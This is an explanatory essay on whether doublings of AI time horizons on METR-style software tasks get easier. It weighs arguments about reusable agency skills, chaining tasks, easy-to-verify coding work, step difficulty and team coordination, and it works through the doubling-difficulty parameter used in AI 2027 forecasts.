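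Longer tasks can demand more skill without demanding new skills. Suppose that planning is the only skill that matters, and that an AI needs it at level 1 for one-hour tasks, level 2 for ten-hour tasks and level 3 for 100-hour tasks. Longer tasks then require no new skills, but each tenfold increase in length requires the same improvement in planning. Later doublings require less improvement only if the required level rises by less each time, for example from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75. Planning may work that way, but the fact that long tasks need few new skills gives no reason to think so.

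Other commenters doubted that "skills" were the right thing to count. An AI that can stay coherent for one hour might have to hold twice as much in working memory to manage two, or else summarise what it knows at a higher level of abstraction. Higher levels of abstraction may quickly get harder to learn. Many students learn one level easily, need a lot of help with the next, and never reach the one after that, although they may have run out of time. One reply about memory was that people doing a ten-year project don't need ten times as much of it at each step as they would for a one-year project. This shows that an intelligent system can manage without the extra memory, but AI developers might need a different design to achieve this.

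AIs also may not gain skills at a constant rate, because examples of long tasks are scarcer than examples of short ones. The commenter who raised this argument said that data become exponentially scarcer for higher-level skills, and that an AI needs to take in more context for each example as tasks lengthen. Developers' compute also grows exponentially, so the effect on the rate depends on whether compute or these obstacles grow faster. The table shows how long the same four increases would take if the rate stayed constant, or if it fell to half or a third of its previous value each time.

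| New skills | Years at a constant rate | Years if the rate halves | Years if the rate falls to a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 13.5 |

Growth in task length is superexponential only if the rate at which AI gains skills falls more slowly than the number of new skills each doubling needs. If the two fall in proportion, growth is exponential. If long-task skills are slower to gain because each one takes more effective compute, a doubling can need fewer new skills than the last without needing less effective compute, which matters more for a forecast.

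But developers can train agents on many varied practice tasks instead of relying on records of human projects. People who expect a speed-up think that what agents learn from these tasks will carry over to longer ones. Most of the disagreement is then about how well it will carry over.

Nobody in the exchange had counted any skills, so the claim that each doubling requires fewer new ones was an assertion. When a reader pointed this out, Kokotajlo responded by explaining the infinite-horizon argument, and described the skills argument as an "intuition pump" and "pretty handwavy". He later came to favour the skills argument, so his case now relies more on the looser of the two.

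Counting skills would not be straightforward either, because Kokotajlo's method places each skill at the length where it first becomes important. One commenter's example of a missing skill is knowing reliably which parts of a task one has already solved. This matters a little in a one-hour task with five parts and a great deal in a month-long task with 500. It would probably count as a skill for short tasks, but an AI might still fail month-long tasks because the AI isn't good enough at this skill. The method therefore tends to find few new skills at long lengths even when long tasks demand a lot of improvement in old ones.

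### Lifland's argument from reusable skills

Lifland's version of the argument doesn't require counting skills. For simplicity, he sorts them into specialised knowledge and long-horizon agency skills. Specialised knowledge stands for whatever helps with very short tasks. Long-horizon agency skills are making and revising plans, sensing which directions are promising, splitting up work, and noticing and correcting mistakes.

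He argues that tasks lasting months or years have a recursive structure. A worker divides the task into subtasks and tries one of them. If the attempt succeeds, the worker goes on to the next subtask, and if it fails, the worker tries again or changes the plan. A subtask may itself need dividing, so the worker uses the same agency skills many times at several levels. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks would mostly take better agency.

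Lifland's best guess is that agency takes less effective compute to improve because it generalises better. Knowing how to configure a database helps little with writing graphics code, but noticing a suspicious test result helps with both. He expects AIs to improve more suddenly at closely related skills than at unrelated ones. He calls this argument less precise than the one from infinite horizons and offers it as an aid to intuition.

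This reduces the effective compute needed for later doublings only if agency becomes a larger part of what an AI lacks for the next doubling, and if a doubling that depends on agency takes less compute than one that depends on knowledge. Suppose the first kind takes two units and the second takes four. As the share of agency rises from zero to a quarter, a half, three quarters and finally everything, the compute needed per doubling falls from 4 units to 3.5, 3, 2.5 and 2, then stays at 2. The argument therefore supports a change from a slower exponential to a faster one, but it doesn't explain why the compute per doubling would keep falling once only agency matters. Lifland also needs the infinite-horizon argument to explain that.

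Flaws in a skill also do more damage when the skill is reused more often. An agent that wrongly marks 1% of its subtasks as finished will usually get through a task with ten subtasks, but it will leave about ten unfinished in a task with 1,000. If the number of subtasks doubles, the agent has to halve its error rate to keep the number left unfinished from rising. If each halving takes the same amount of effective compute, each doubling of task length does too, however widely the skill applies.

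The shift towards agency may already have begun on much shorter tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth of horizons mainly to greater reliability, adapting to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. Most of these look more like agency than specialised knowledge, yet horizons grew only roughly exponentially while AIs were improving at them. This is weak evidence against Lifland, since METR offered the list as an impression and he expects doublings to become substantially easier only once tasks take weeks to months. He feels that a four-month project involves much more planning and error correction than a one-month project, and that this difference is larger than the one between a four-hour and a one-hour project. But that shows only that long projects demand more agency. Someone who doubted that agency was easy for AIs to acquire could take it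 as a reason to expect long tasks to be harder.

Critics on LessWrong have mostly attacked the idea that agency is one general ability. One pointed out that Lifland's loop of trying, failing and revising also describes a colony of bacteria evolving resistance to an antibiotic, so it can't capture everything a human planner does. The critic asked how Lifland could know that tasks of 12 or 48 hours don't require new ways of representing a problem. Another critic had expected reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, to learn a compact method for reasoning productively for any length of time. This critic now thinks each model has a roughly fixed limit on how long it can do so, and that OpenAI had to scale up from o1 to o3 to extend it. The critic expects the same of agents, with each extension requiring much more compute.

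Developers have since extended the limit from o3's horizon of about 110 minutes to perhaps a working week. But the critic's prediction was about how much compute each extension would take, which horizon lengths don't measure.

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, also had doubts. He recalls in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* that he wasn't persuaded that humans have "meta-skills" that let them do projects of any length. A forecaster from the AI Futures Project had told him it seemed extremely unintuitive that going from million-year tasks to ten-million-year tasks should take as much effective compute as going from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks. The forecaster conceded that the two of them mainly had different intuitions. Someone could share the forecaster's intuition about million-year tasks and still think that going from one week to ten weeks takes as much effective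 compute as going from one hour to ten hours. The range from hours to weeks is the one that matters for forecasts of automated coding.

### Chaining weeks into a year

Another argument for easier doublings is that an AI could do a year-long task as a series of week-long ones, so it wouldn't need to be much more skilled to do the longer task. Ajeya Cotra of METR gives a detailed version in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, early 2026). She observes that longer human tasks seem easier to divide. Several people can hardly share a one-hour debugging job, because each action depends on what the last one revealed. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to divide, though its parts keep affecting each other. A month-long project may benefit from a design document and separate assignments, and teams nearly always divide projects that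 take several person-years.

Cotra therefore suspects that most software projects that take many person-months are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If that were entirely true, AIs that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size. Some AIs would act as managers and assign the work, and all of them would keep good enough records that none had to understand the whole project.

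She thinks this probably won't fully work, because projects benefit when everyone involved has a sense of the bigger picture that written assignments don't capture. Dividing a six-month project well enough that workers don't need that sense might itself be a two-month task, which an AI limited to 80-hour tasks couldn't do.

Chaining makes later doublings easier only if dividing up a project takes a smaller share of its length as projects get longer. If the share is always a third, an AI with a two-month horizon can run six-month projects and an AI with a four-month horizon can run one-year projects. Chaining then triples the length of project an AI can handle, but doubling that length still requires doubling the horizon. If dividing up a two-year project took only four months, doubling the horizon from two months to four would quadruple the length of project an AI can handle, from six months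 to two years. AIs might get closer to this than humans do. Cotra notes that AIs are much cheaper and more patient than people, so they could write far more documentation than human teams bother with.

Success rates are a further problem. An AI with a 50% horizon of one week fails about half of week-long tasks. If a year's project were 50 such tasks, the AI succeeded at each independently, and any failure ruined the project, its chance of finishing would be less than one in a quadrillion. To finish half the time, it would need a success rate of about 98.6% on each task. Retrying solves this if the AI can tell when a week's work has failed, because it would then need only about 100 attempts in all. But GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of METR's two-hour tasks. If week-long tasks are similar, a year-long project will almost certainly include some that the AI can't do no matter how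 often it tries.

One of Cotra's colleagues proposed measuring a task by how long it would take a large team rather than one person. On METR's tasks of up to about 20 hours, the two times have been very similar, but they could diverge quickly on longer projects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tasks taking a team 20, 40, 80 and 160 hours would take one person 20, 60, 300 and 2,400 hours. If an AI's horizon in team time doubled at a steady pace, its horizon in solo time would grow by factors of 3, then 5, then 8. Cotra wrote that if her colleague was right, solo time should start to grow superexponentially "about now". As in the chess example, the speed-up would come from the human side of the comparison, because one person working alone gets slower relative to a team as projects get bigger.

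The chaining argument is about real work, but METR measures AIs on test tasks. A LessWrong writer who finds superexponential growth plausible called the argument "slightly sneaky" for this reason. The writer thinks METR's day-long tasks are more like the trial exercises companies give job applicants than an ordinary day's work, and AIs already pass many such exercises without being able to do the jobs. By the time an AI can do a real week of work, its horizon on METR's tasks may be several months. If so, chaining would start to help at a longer METR horizon than the argument suggests.

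METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) supports the distinction between passing tests and doing usable work. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, AIs fix real problems in open-source software and an automated grader tests the results. METR asked maintainers to review such fixes, and they would have rejected many that passed the tests. METR doesn't regard this as a fundamental limit on what AIs can do, since better prompting or human feedback might help. But if a week's work passes its tests and still isn't good enough to build on, it can't serve well as one step in a longer task.

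### Software tasks that are easy to check

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, argues that the speed-up has already started for programming tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check and which can be done with ideas already on the internet. He makes this claim in the non-profit's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (spring 2026), where SWE stands for software engineering. He tentatively estimated that on 1 March 2026 the best publicly available models, if set up well, had a 50% horizon of between one month and several years on such tasks, at no more than roughly the cost of human labour.

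His central estimate was that horizons on these tasks were about 20 times as long as on METR's suite. He had previously expected a factor of about four. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's suite at the time, so a factor of 20 would give about 240 hours, or six working weeks.

When a task is easy to check, an AI can write tests and then work for a very long time on passing them. If it gets confused or makes a bad decision, it can find the mistake from a failing test and repair it. Easy checking also helps during training, because developers can reward correct results automatically. Greenblatt infers that an AI that keeps noticing and repairing its mistakes could continue indefinitely, so beyond some point each doubling of task length is easier than the last. He thinks AIs reach that point sooner on easily checked tasks because recovering from a mistake on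 them takes less general ability.

*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, a LessWrong post, points out a limit to this. If some errors are unrecoverable and their probability never falls to zero, the horizon stays finite. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake per hour at random, and any mistake it fails to catch ruins the task. If r is the share of mistakes it catches, its 50% horizon in hours is

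h = ln 2 / (1 − r)

| Mistakes caught | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 hours |
| 95% | 14 hours |
| 97.5% | 28 hours |
| 98.75% | 55 hours |

The three doublings require improvements of 5, 2.5 and 1.25 percentage points, so each looks easier than the last. But each also requires the agent to halve the share of mistakes it misses, which makes them look equally hard. Greenblatt's conclusion follows if difficulty depends on percentage points, but not if it depends on halvings. Good tests are a reason to favour his view, because they might let an agent go from catching most mistakes to catching practically all of those the tests cover, but they don't help it catch other mistakes.

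Greenblatt's evidence comes partly from his own experiments. He gave AIs two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years, and estimates that the AIs did 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. In one project, the AIs' program beat or nearly beat a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and missing features. In the other, the program looked likely to end up mostly worse than the best open-source alternative. The code quality was low in both. He had spent one or two hours writing guidance, and had to remind the AIs to keep going, clean up their code and work on the right things. He hasn't disclosed what the projects were, so nobody else can check his estimates. He also cites a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run, which Claude wrote almost entirely by itself.

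More public evidence comes from MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR. In *MirrorCode*, Rein (2026) announced the preliminary results in April as evidence that AI could already do some weeks-long coding tasks. The AI can run a program but can't see its source code, and it has to rebuild the entire program so that the output matches the original's exactly, including on tests that the AI never sees. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, a range of about three doublings. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, an AI worked on one large task for 19 days without human involvement, at a cost of $2,600.

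MirrorCode has its own weaknesses as evidence. Epoch AI warns that models may have seen the original programs' code in training. In a reply included in *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a METR employee regretted that MirrorCode had turned out less representative of the kinds of tasks in METR's existing suite, and that models seemed to have partly mastered it while it was still in development.

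This is good evidence that horizons on easily checked tasks are long, but much weaker evidence that they are growing superexponentially. If they had always been 20 times as long as horizons on METR's suite, and METR's had grown exponentially, they would have too. For their growth to be superexponential in that case, the gap must have widened. The factor of four that Greenblatt had expected doesn't establish that it did, because it was a prediction rather than an earlier measurement. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes MirrorCode's developers as estimating that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. That is fast progress, but two scores a year apart aren't enough to tell whether doublings were getting easier.

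Another objection is that these tasks aren't really long. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* proposed measuring a project by how long each person would need to stay on it if an unlimited number of people could take turns. Someone rebuilding a program could pick one failing test, look up what the original does, fix that one thing and leave. Workers with a few days each could probably finish the project this way, though they would make many mistakes in anything the tests didn't cover, much as AIs do. By this measure, the horizon might be a few days or a week instead of months. This fits METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), which describes a horizon as an amount of serial, or connected, human labour.

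Greenblatt broadly agreed, and thought a horizon of a few days was reasonably likely on that definition. He would cap the total labour at about 100 times what the task normally requires, since unlimited labour makes the measure meaningless. He also thought AIs may soon be better than people at taking over half-finished work, because they read notes quickly and can write good ones. A one-week horizon would mean more on this definition than on METR's, since an AI that could match an endless series of people who each work for a week might speed up AI research a lot.

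It is uncertain how much of AI research is like this. The LessWrong writer who criticised the chaining argument guesses that most projects at AI companies last under six months and that the work there is unusually easy to split up. But work that splits easily may still be hard to check. Greenblatt thinks most research at these companies needs either expensive experiments or good judgement, and he finds that AIs' judgement is improving much more slowly than their general ability as agents. The parts that fit his description include building internal tools and writing faster versions of precisely specified experiments. He estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and so 40 to 60 times shorter than on easily checked software tasks. When he gave the AIs a hard AI research problem that was easy to check but already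 well optimised, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue.

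## Why long tasks may be harder than their length suggests

A task can take a person a long time because it has many steps or because some of the steps are hard, and METR's timing records only the total.

One task in METR's suite is long mainly because it is hard. The AI has to find two inputs that produce the same output in a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for condensing data. In *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), METR researcher David Rein said that this task depends somewhat more on expertise than on a long series of actions. One has to know which published attacks might work and how to adapt them. By contrast, adding fifty levels to a simple video game takes a great many steps, but few of them are hard.

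### Many steps or hard steps

A LessWrong post explains the difference with a chess tree. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, which makes 400 combinations. If every position offered 20 moves, there would be about ten trillion ways to play the first five moves on each side. Most strong players seriously consider only about four first moves, and a player who considered only four moves at every turn would have about a million lines to examine. But the player may discard the best move. In one of the post's examples, a player whose queen is under attack considers only moves that deal with the attack directly, and so overlooks a check that forces the opponent to move the king.

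A solver can fail because the right move is too hard to find, or because it makes a random mistake somewhere in a long task. Greater skill largely overcomes the first problem, however many possible moves there are, but the chance of a random mistake grows with every additional step.

If hard steps limit AIs, doublings should eventually take less additional skill. Once an AI can find every step that human professionals can find, no single step blocks it, and its horizon should grow superexponentially until random slips become the limit. According to the post, growth should stay exponential if slips are already the limit, but it is hard to tell which limit applies now because METR's longer tasks have more steps than its shorter ones and are also harder.

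A short calculation shows what slips imply. Suppose a task has n steps, each step fails independently with probability ε, and any failure ruins the task. The success rate is

(1 − ε)ⁿ

To succeed 50% of the time, an AI can have a per-step error rate, ε, of at most about 1.15% over 60 steps and 0.58% over 120. Each doubling of the number of steps requires roughly halving ε, so asking whether later doublings take less additional skill amounts to asking whether later halvings do.

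A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum treats the failure rate as the share of steps that an AI doesn't know how to do, rather than how often it slips. On this view, longer tasks are harder because they have more steps and so are more likely to include one that the AI can't do. This fits GPT-5's consistent failures on some two-hour tasks better than random slips do.

If the difficulty of steps follows a bell curve, an AI has to master steps that are 0.25 standard deviations harder to reduce the share it can't do from 1.15% to 0.58%. The next two halvings take 0.23 and 0.22, so each doubling of task length takes about 7% less improvement than the last. The improvement needed shrinks because extremely hard steps are very rare on a bell curve. If they were somewhat more common, every halving could take the same improvement, or later ones could take more. Nobody has measured how hard the steps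 of long tasks are, and the answer would depend on the difficulty scale used.

The same writer guesses that AIs learn new steps mainly from more training data, and that the share of steps they can't do falls as a power of the amount of data. If that share were inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, for example, each halving would take four times as much data. Each doubling of task length would then require the same proportional increase in data, which would support neither side.

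The steps may change as tasks get longer. Long projects can contain more repetition and more ways around an obstacle. If doubling the length adds only 50% more distinct challenges, the AI has to cut its failure rate by a third instead of a half. But long projects may need harder planning. If doubling the length makes each step 20% more likely to fail, the AI has to improve by a factor of 2.4 instead of 2. If these effects are equally strong at every length, each doubling still takes the same additional skill, even when long tasks are harder than their length suggests.

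People who expect doublings to get easier can reply that the calculation assumes that a single failure ruins the task. If Lifland is right about reusable skills, getting better at repairing mistakes would lower the failure rate on every kind of step, so one improvement could halve that rate several times.

Some doublings of length may add hardly any difficulty. *Where's my ten minute AGI* notes that AIs can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. The LessWrong writer adds that long tasks are much easier to design than hard ones. If designers extend their test suites mainly by adding steps, horizons could grow faster without AIs gaining skill any faster.

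Other long tasks are hard in ways that human time doesn't capture. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, another LessWrong post, asks in what sense Roald Amundsen's voyage through the Northwest Passage, which took about three years, was three fifths as hard as Claude Shannon's discovery of information theory, which took about five. A commenter answered that expeditions are difficult in a different way from research, and that METR's tasks are closer to research. But software work also varies widely, from making a web page to inventing a new design for AI models.

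The post also argues that problems with precise, automatic tests tend to be easier than others, because anyone who can write the test already knows what a solution looks like. Nearly all of METR's tasks have such tests. Rein mentioned a colleague who would call hardly any of them messy, partly because the instructions specify what to do, while much of the challenge in real work is deciding what to do. If longer real projects leave more of these decisions to the worker, later doublings take more additional skill in practice than on METR's tasks. People who expect later doublings to demand less additional skill reply that deciding what to do is itself a general skill, which an AI could learn once and use on projects of any length.

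### Experience that task length leaves out

METR starts its clock when a professional begins the task, so the years that person spent learning the trade don't count. Filan worried that this compresses the range of difficulty. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand and solving a simple differential equation both take a couple of minutes for people who know how, so they count as equally difficult by task length, even though far fewer people can solve the equation.

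Rein replied that METR leaves out expertise on purpose. Other benchmarks already measure whether AIs can answer questions that few people can. AIs do very well on those benchmarks but fail at some ordinary errands. He wants to measure something more like the number of actions a task requires, which he thinks may be closer to agency. This aim is sensible, and leaving out expertise doesn't bias the comparison between doublings as long as short and long tasks require similar expertise.

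The blogger titotal, a computational physicist who has not worked in an AI lab, argues in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that successive doublings of task length don't demand less additional skill. An amateur could do a week-long programming job by following tutorials and copying code, but a year-long job needs someone with years of experience. The year-long job takes 50 times as many working hours. That figure leaves out the years of learning the job requires, so doublings between a week and a year would demand more additional skill than the hours suggest. Titotal expects the difference to be even larger for language models, because they rely on examples and there are far more tutorials for short tasks.

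*AI 2027* raises a related doubt in a passage that titotal quotes. Its comparison of one-day and one-month tasks is about humans, and it is unclear whether the comparison carries over to AIs. AIs had so far relied more on knowledge and less on general reasoning than humans do, and each longer horizon might require a lot of training on tasks of that length.

The best reply is that the need for experience probably levels off. A programmer with ten years of experience who can lead a one-year project can probably lead a two-year one. AIs also know far more than any amateur, so they may lack only what people learn through practice, such as which design decisions will cause trouble months later. But even if this reply is right, the doublings between a week and a year could be the hardest, and forecasts of automated coding depend heavily on that range. If doublings get easier only for tasks longer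 than a year, that wouldn't bring the forecasts forward much.

### Counting only the people who succeed

Rein gave several reasons for leaving failed human attempts out of estimates of task length. An attempt might fail because METR chose someone who had never used an important tool, the equipment broke, or the person got bored. Because METR pays bonuses for success, people may also give up early on a hard task to move on to one they are more likely to complete. A success, however, shows that someone can do the task in the recorded time. METR could include the failures by using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to allow for patients whose outcome they don't yet know, but METR would need more attempts at each task.

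Leaving out failed attempts can matter a lot for very ambitious tasks. Suppose 100 mathematicians each spend seven years on a problem and only one solves it. METR's rule makes this a seven-year task. A simple survival estimate divides the total effort by the number of successes, which gives 700 years, or 6.6 more doublings. The seven years Wiles spent on Fermat's Last Theorem understate its difficulty in the same way. They also leave out the earlier mathematics he built on, as the commenter who proposed the example acknowledged.

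Failures make later doublings harder only if they become more common as tasks lengthen:

| Recorded length | Share who succeed | Effort per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 2 | 2 years |
| 2 years | 1 in 4 | 8 years |
| 4 years | 1 in 8 | 32 years |

With these invented shares, effort per success quadruples each time the recorded task length doubles, so each recorded doubling counts as two doublings of effort. If half of the people succeeded at every length, it would count as one. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the effect appears small on METR's existing tasks, but it could be much larger for research that takes years.

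The commenter concluded from this that an AI with a ten-year horizon on METR's definition might already be an AGI. It would complete half of the tasks that take successful people ten years. Most people who attempt such ambitious tasks might fail even with a whole lifetime to work on them, so there might be nothing humans can do that the AI can't.

This supports the case for AGI soon because AIs need fewer doublings to match humans, even though each later doubling takes more additional skill. People who expect later doublings to get easier have a better reply, which is that selection probably matters less in engineering than in mathematics. Skilled programmers can often finish a two-year project, if late or with fewer features, while most attempts at a famous open problem produce no proof. Forecasts of automated coding are mainly about engineering, though AI research also includes open problems.

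### Work trials and jobs

Success at short tasks predicts success at long ones less well for AIs than for people. The LessWrong writer who called the chaining argument "slightly sneaky" observes that people who do well at week-long tasks also tend to do well at tasks that take months. Employers sometimes rely on this when they give candidates a week-long trial before hiring them for years. AIs already pass many work trials but can do far fewer of the corresponding jobs, so an AI that passes a trial may still need much more skill to do the job. AIs also do well on short IQ tests, which seem to predict career success in humans but reveal almost nothing about how useful an AI is.

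A job trial can work for humans even though it doesn't test everything the job needs. Nearly all human candidates can remember what they decided last month and learn from their colleagues, so employers have little reason to test for these abilities. An AI might pass the trial without having either. The fact that humans need little additional skill to go from the trial to the job is therefore little reason to expect the same of AIs. This removes one reason for thinking that later doublings take less additional skill, though it doesn't prove that they take more.

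Long tasks could be harder for AIs because they require learning along the way. A person in the twelfth month of a project understands it far better than a newcomer would. A commenter on *The “Length” of “Horizons”* noted that task length doesn't adequately capture this kind of learning. An AI that can't learn as it works has to rely on notes and on rereading earlier work, and it has more to recover as the project grows. This would raise the additional skill needed for each doubling, unless the AI's notes become good enough to replace what a person would have learned.

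*Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that most people's jobs don't require much planning or execution over periods longer than a month. Someone can do such a job well for ten years without ever completing a year-long task. If a week's trial predicts how well someone will do a job, that may be because the job consists largely of short tasks. In that case, the trial is weak evidence about performance on year-long tasks, even for humans.

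The LessWrong writer still finds it plausible that each doubling of task length gets easier. AIs may fail at jobs because real work differs from tests, not because jobs last longer. The writer thinks an AI that can do weeks of real work could plausibly do years of it with slight modifications. Checking this would require comparing how AIs perform on real tasks of different lengths, because passing longer tests wouldn't show which explanation is right.

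### Teams and outside feedback

Large projects usually involve many people, which makes it unclear how long they are. In the discussion of METR's first paper, one commenter suggested treating 160 years of human time as what an organisation of 160 people can achieve in one year. Another objected that software development is nowhere near that simple, and cited *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book by the software engineer Fred Brooks. According to Brooks's law, adding people to a late software project makes it later, because experienced members have to train the new ones and there are more people to coordinate. Doubling a team from 10 to 20 people increases the number of pairs of members from 45 to 190.

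Suppose that each member of a team loses 2% of their working time for every colleague they have to coordinate with.

| Team size | Time left for the work itself | Useful work in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92% | 4.6 person-years |
| 10 | 82% | 8.2 person-years |
| 20 | 62% | 12.4 person-years |
| 40 | 22% | 8.8 person-years |

Doubling a team from 5 people to 10 increases its useful work by 78%, and doubling it from 10 to 20 increases it by 51%. Doubling it from 20 to 40 reduces the team's useful work. If a forecaster measured task length in total person-years, later doublings would add less useful work, so they would require less additional skill from an AI that didn't lose time to coordination. titotal first wrote that an AI able to do a thousand-year task would be a superintelligence, but changed this to "extremely powerful" after someone pointed out that some existing software took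 a thousand person-years to develop.

METR measures task length in serial labour, so person-years are the wrong unit. One person might need less time than a team's total, because nobody has to coordinate, or more, because that person has to learn every speciality. Another commenter suggested that 20 people with eight years might achieve much more than 160 people with one year or one person with 160 years, depending on the task. Two forecasters could therefore disagree by several doublings about the length of the same project.

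Using many copies of an AI would avoid only part of the extra work that Brooks described. The copies all start with the same knowledge, so they don't need to train one another, and people who expect each doubling to demand less additional skill can point to this. But the copies still have to keep track of each other's changes.

Outside feedback raises a similar problem. People seldom do months of software work without hearing from users, managers or colleagues. A six-month project with a review every two weeks could count as one six-month task or as thirteen two-week tasks.

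The choice greatly affects how much skill an AI needs. In the earlier calculation, a task of 1,200 steps with no correction allows a failure rate of only about 0.06% per step. Now suppose that a reviewer checks the work every 60 steps, detects any failure and has the AI redo that part. The AI can then complete the task with a failure rate of 1.15% per step, making two attempts at each part on average. Extending the project to 2,400 steps would take more time but would not require greater reliability. Feedback therefore reduces the additional skill that each doubling demands, in this extreme case to zero.

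Long tasks may be harder for an AI than their length suggests if the people timed on them received feedback and the AI doesn't. A one-day task may involve no reviews, but a six-month project could involve a dozen, so the AI's disadvantage would grow with the length of the task. METR stresses that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work independently, but its definition of the term doesn't specify how much help the AI should get on tasks that people normally do with help.

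People who expect each doubling of task length to demand less additional skill can reasonably count on AI companies to review their AIs' work, or to have other AIs review it. Whether this is enough depends on what is being forecast. A supervised AI can rely on human reviewers to recognise bad work, but an AI that replaces the company's programmers would also have to do most of the reviewing.

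## How forecasts put a number on the claim

The AI Futures Project expresses the claim in its forecasts as a single number, the doubling difficulty growth factor, or d. It is the effective compute required for one horizon doubling, divided by the effective compute required for the previous doubling. At d = 0.9, each doubling requires 10% less effective compute than the last, so horizon growth is superexponential when measured against effective compute. Growth is exponential at d = 1 and subexponential when d is above 1.

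The forecasts handle AI help with research separately, by letting effective compute grow faster as AIs become more helpful. This help makes a forecast with d = 1 grow faster than exponentially over time, and titotal complained that the project still called such a forecast "exponential". The project then added a note that the word describes the forecast before counting this help.

### What many doublings cost

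The project defines d in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The next doubling of the horizon requires τ orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more effective compute. The doubling after that requires dτ, the third d²τ, and so on. For example, if τ is 0.5, the first doubling takes about 3.2 times as much effective compute as developers have now. If d is 0.9, the second takes about 2.8 times that amount.

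The total cost of n doublings is

C = τ + dτ + d²τ + … + dⁿ⁻¹τ

Multiplying every term by d gives the same series moved along by one place. Subtracting that from the original cancels everything except the first term, τ, and the last, dⁿτ. This leaves C(1 − d) = τ(1 − dⁿ), so

C = τ(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

When d is below 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the total requirement approaches τ/(1 − d). Infinitely many doublings, and so an infinite horizon, require only 10 times as much as the first doubling at d = 0.9, 12.5 times as much at d = 0.92, and 100 times as much at d = 0.99. A forecaster who uses this formula with any d below 1 is therefore assuming that horizons become infinite at a finite level of effective compute, which is a stronger claim than that later doublings are easier.

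The formula also gives the horizon at each point along the way. Let u be the share of τ/(1 − d) that developers have already covered. Then dⁿ = 1 − u, and solving for n gives

h = h₀(1 − u)^(ln 2 / ln d)

where h₀ is the starting horizon. At d = 0.9 the exponent is about −6.6. A horizon that starts at 15 minutes reaches 24 hours when developers are halfway to the limit, and about 470 working years when they are 90% of the way. Past the limit the formula stops making sense. When titotal used *AI 2027*'s values to calculate the horizon in 2030, the answer was a complex number.

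The simpler of *AI 2027*'s two forecasting models started from a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years, or about 20,000 hours. That is 80,000 times the starting horizon, or 16.3 doublings, which take 16.3τ at d = 1 but 8.2τ at d = 0.9. His co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. For the project's later model, Lifland raised his requirement to roughly 125 years.

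| Required horizon, starting from 15 minutes | Cost at d = 1 | Cost at d = 0.92 | Cost at d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10.0τ | 7.1τ | 6.5τ |
| 10 years | 16.3τ | 9.3τ | 8.2τ |
| 125 years | 19.9τ | 10.1τ | 8.8τ |
| Infinite | never reached | 12.5τ | 10τ |

Raising the required horizon from ten years to 125 adds 3.6τ at d = 1 but only 0.6τ at d = 0.9. If a forecaster is confident that d is 0.9, uncertainty about how long a horizon automation requires therefore hardly affects the date. The value of d matters much more if the required horizon is very long.

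If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, these compute requirements can be converted into time. *AI 2027* put the current doubling time at 4.5 months. At that rate, and without any help from AI, reaching the ten-year horizon would take about six years at d = 1 and about three at d = 0.9. Reaching an infinite horizon would take 45 months at d = 0.9.

Assuming a constant d also means predicting how quickly the doubling time will shrink over the next few years. At d = 0.9, the time left until the horizon becomes infinite is always ten times the current doubling time, so a doubling time of 4.5 months gives 45 months. Two years later, 21 months would remain, and the doubling time should have fallen to 2.1 months. If it were still 4.5 months, repeating the calculation with d = 0.9 would give another 45 months, making the forecast date two years later than before.

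### The values forecasters have used

*AI 2027* gave superexponential and exponential growth a weight of 45% each, and subexponential growth 10%. In the superexponential case, it fixed d at 0.9 with no uncertainty, which titotal criticised because so much depended on a value that looked arbitrary. The project has since acknowledged that it spent little time comparing functions before it published the forecast and chose a simple one.

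The caption of a chart published with *AI 2027* gave a different value, describing each doubling as 15% easier, which would be d = 0.85. The project later found that the code had applied the 15% each time the logarithm of the horizon doubled, rather than the horizon itself, so the published curve didn't match the caption.

Readers can judge whether 0.9 was a sensible choice by working out what it implies for the scenario's claim that doubling from one month is easier than doubling from one day. A month is 4.4 doublings longer than a day in working time, or 4.9 in calendar time. Raising 0.9 to those powers gives 0.63 and 0.60, so the later doubling is about 60% as hard as the earlier one. That makes it about 40% easier, not "60% easier" as titotal described it.

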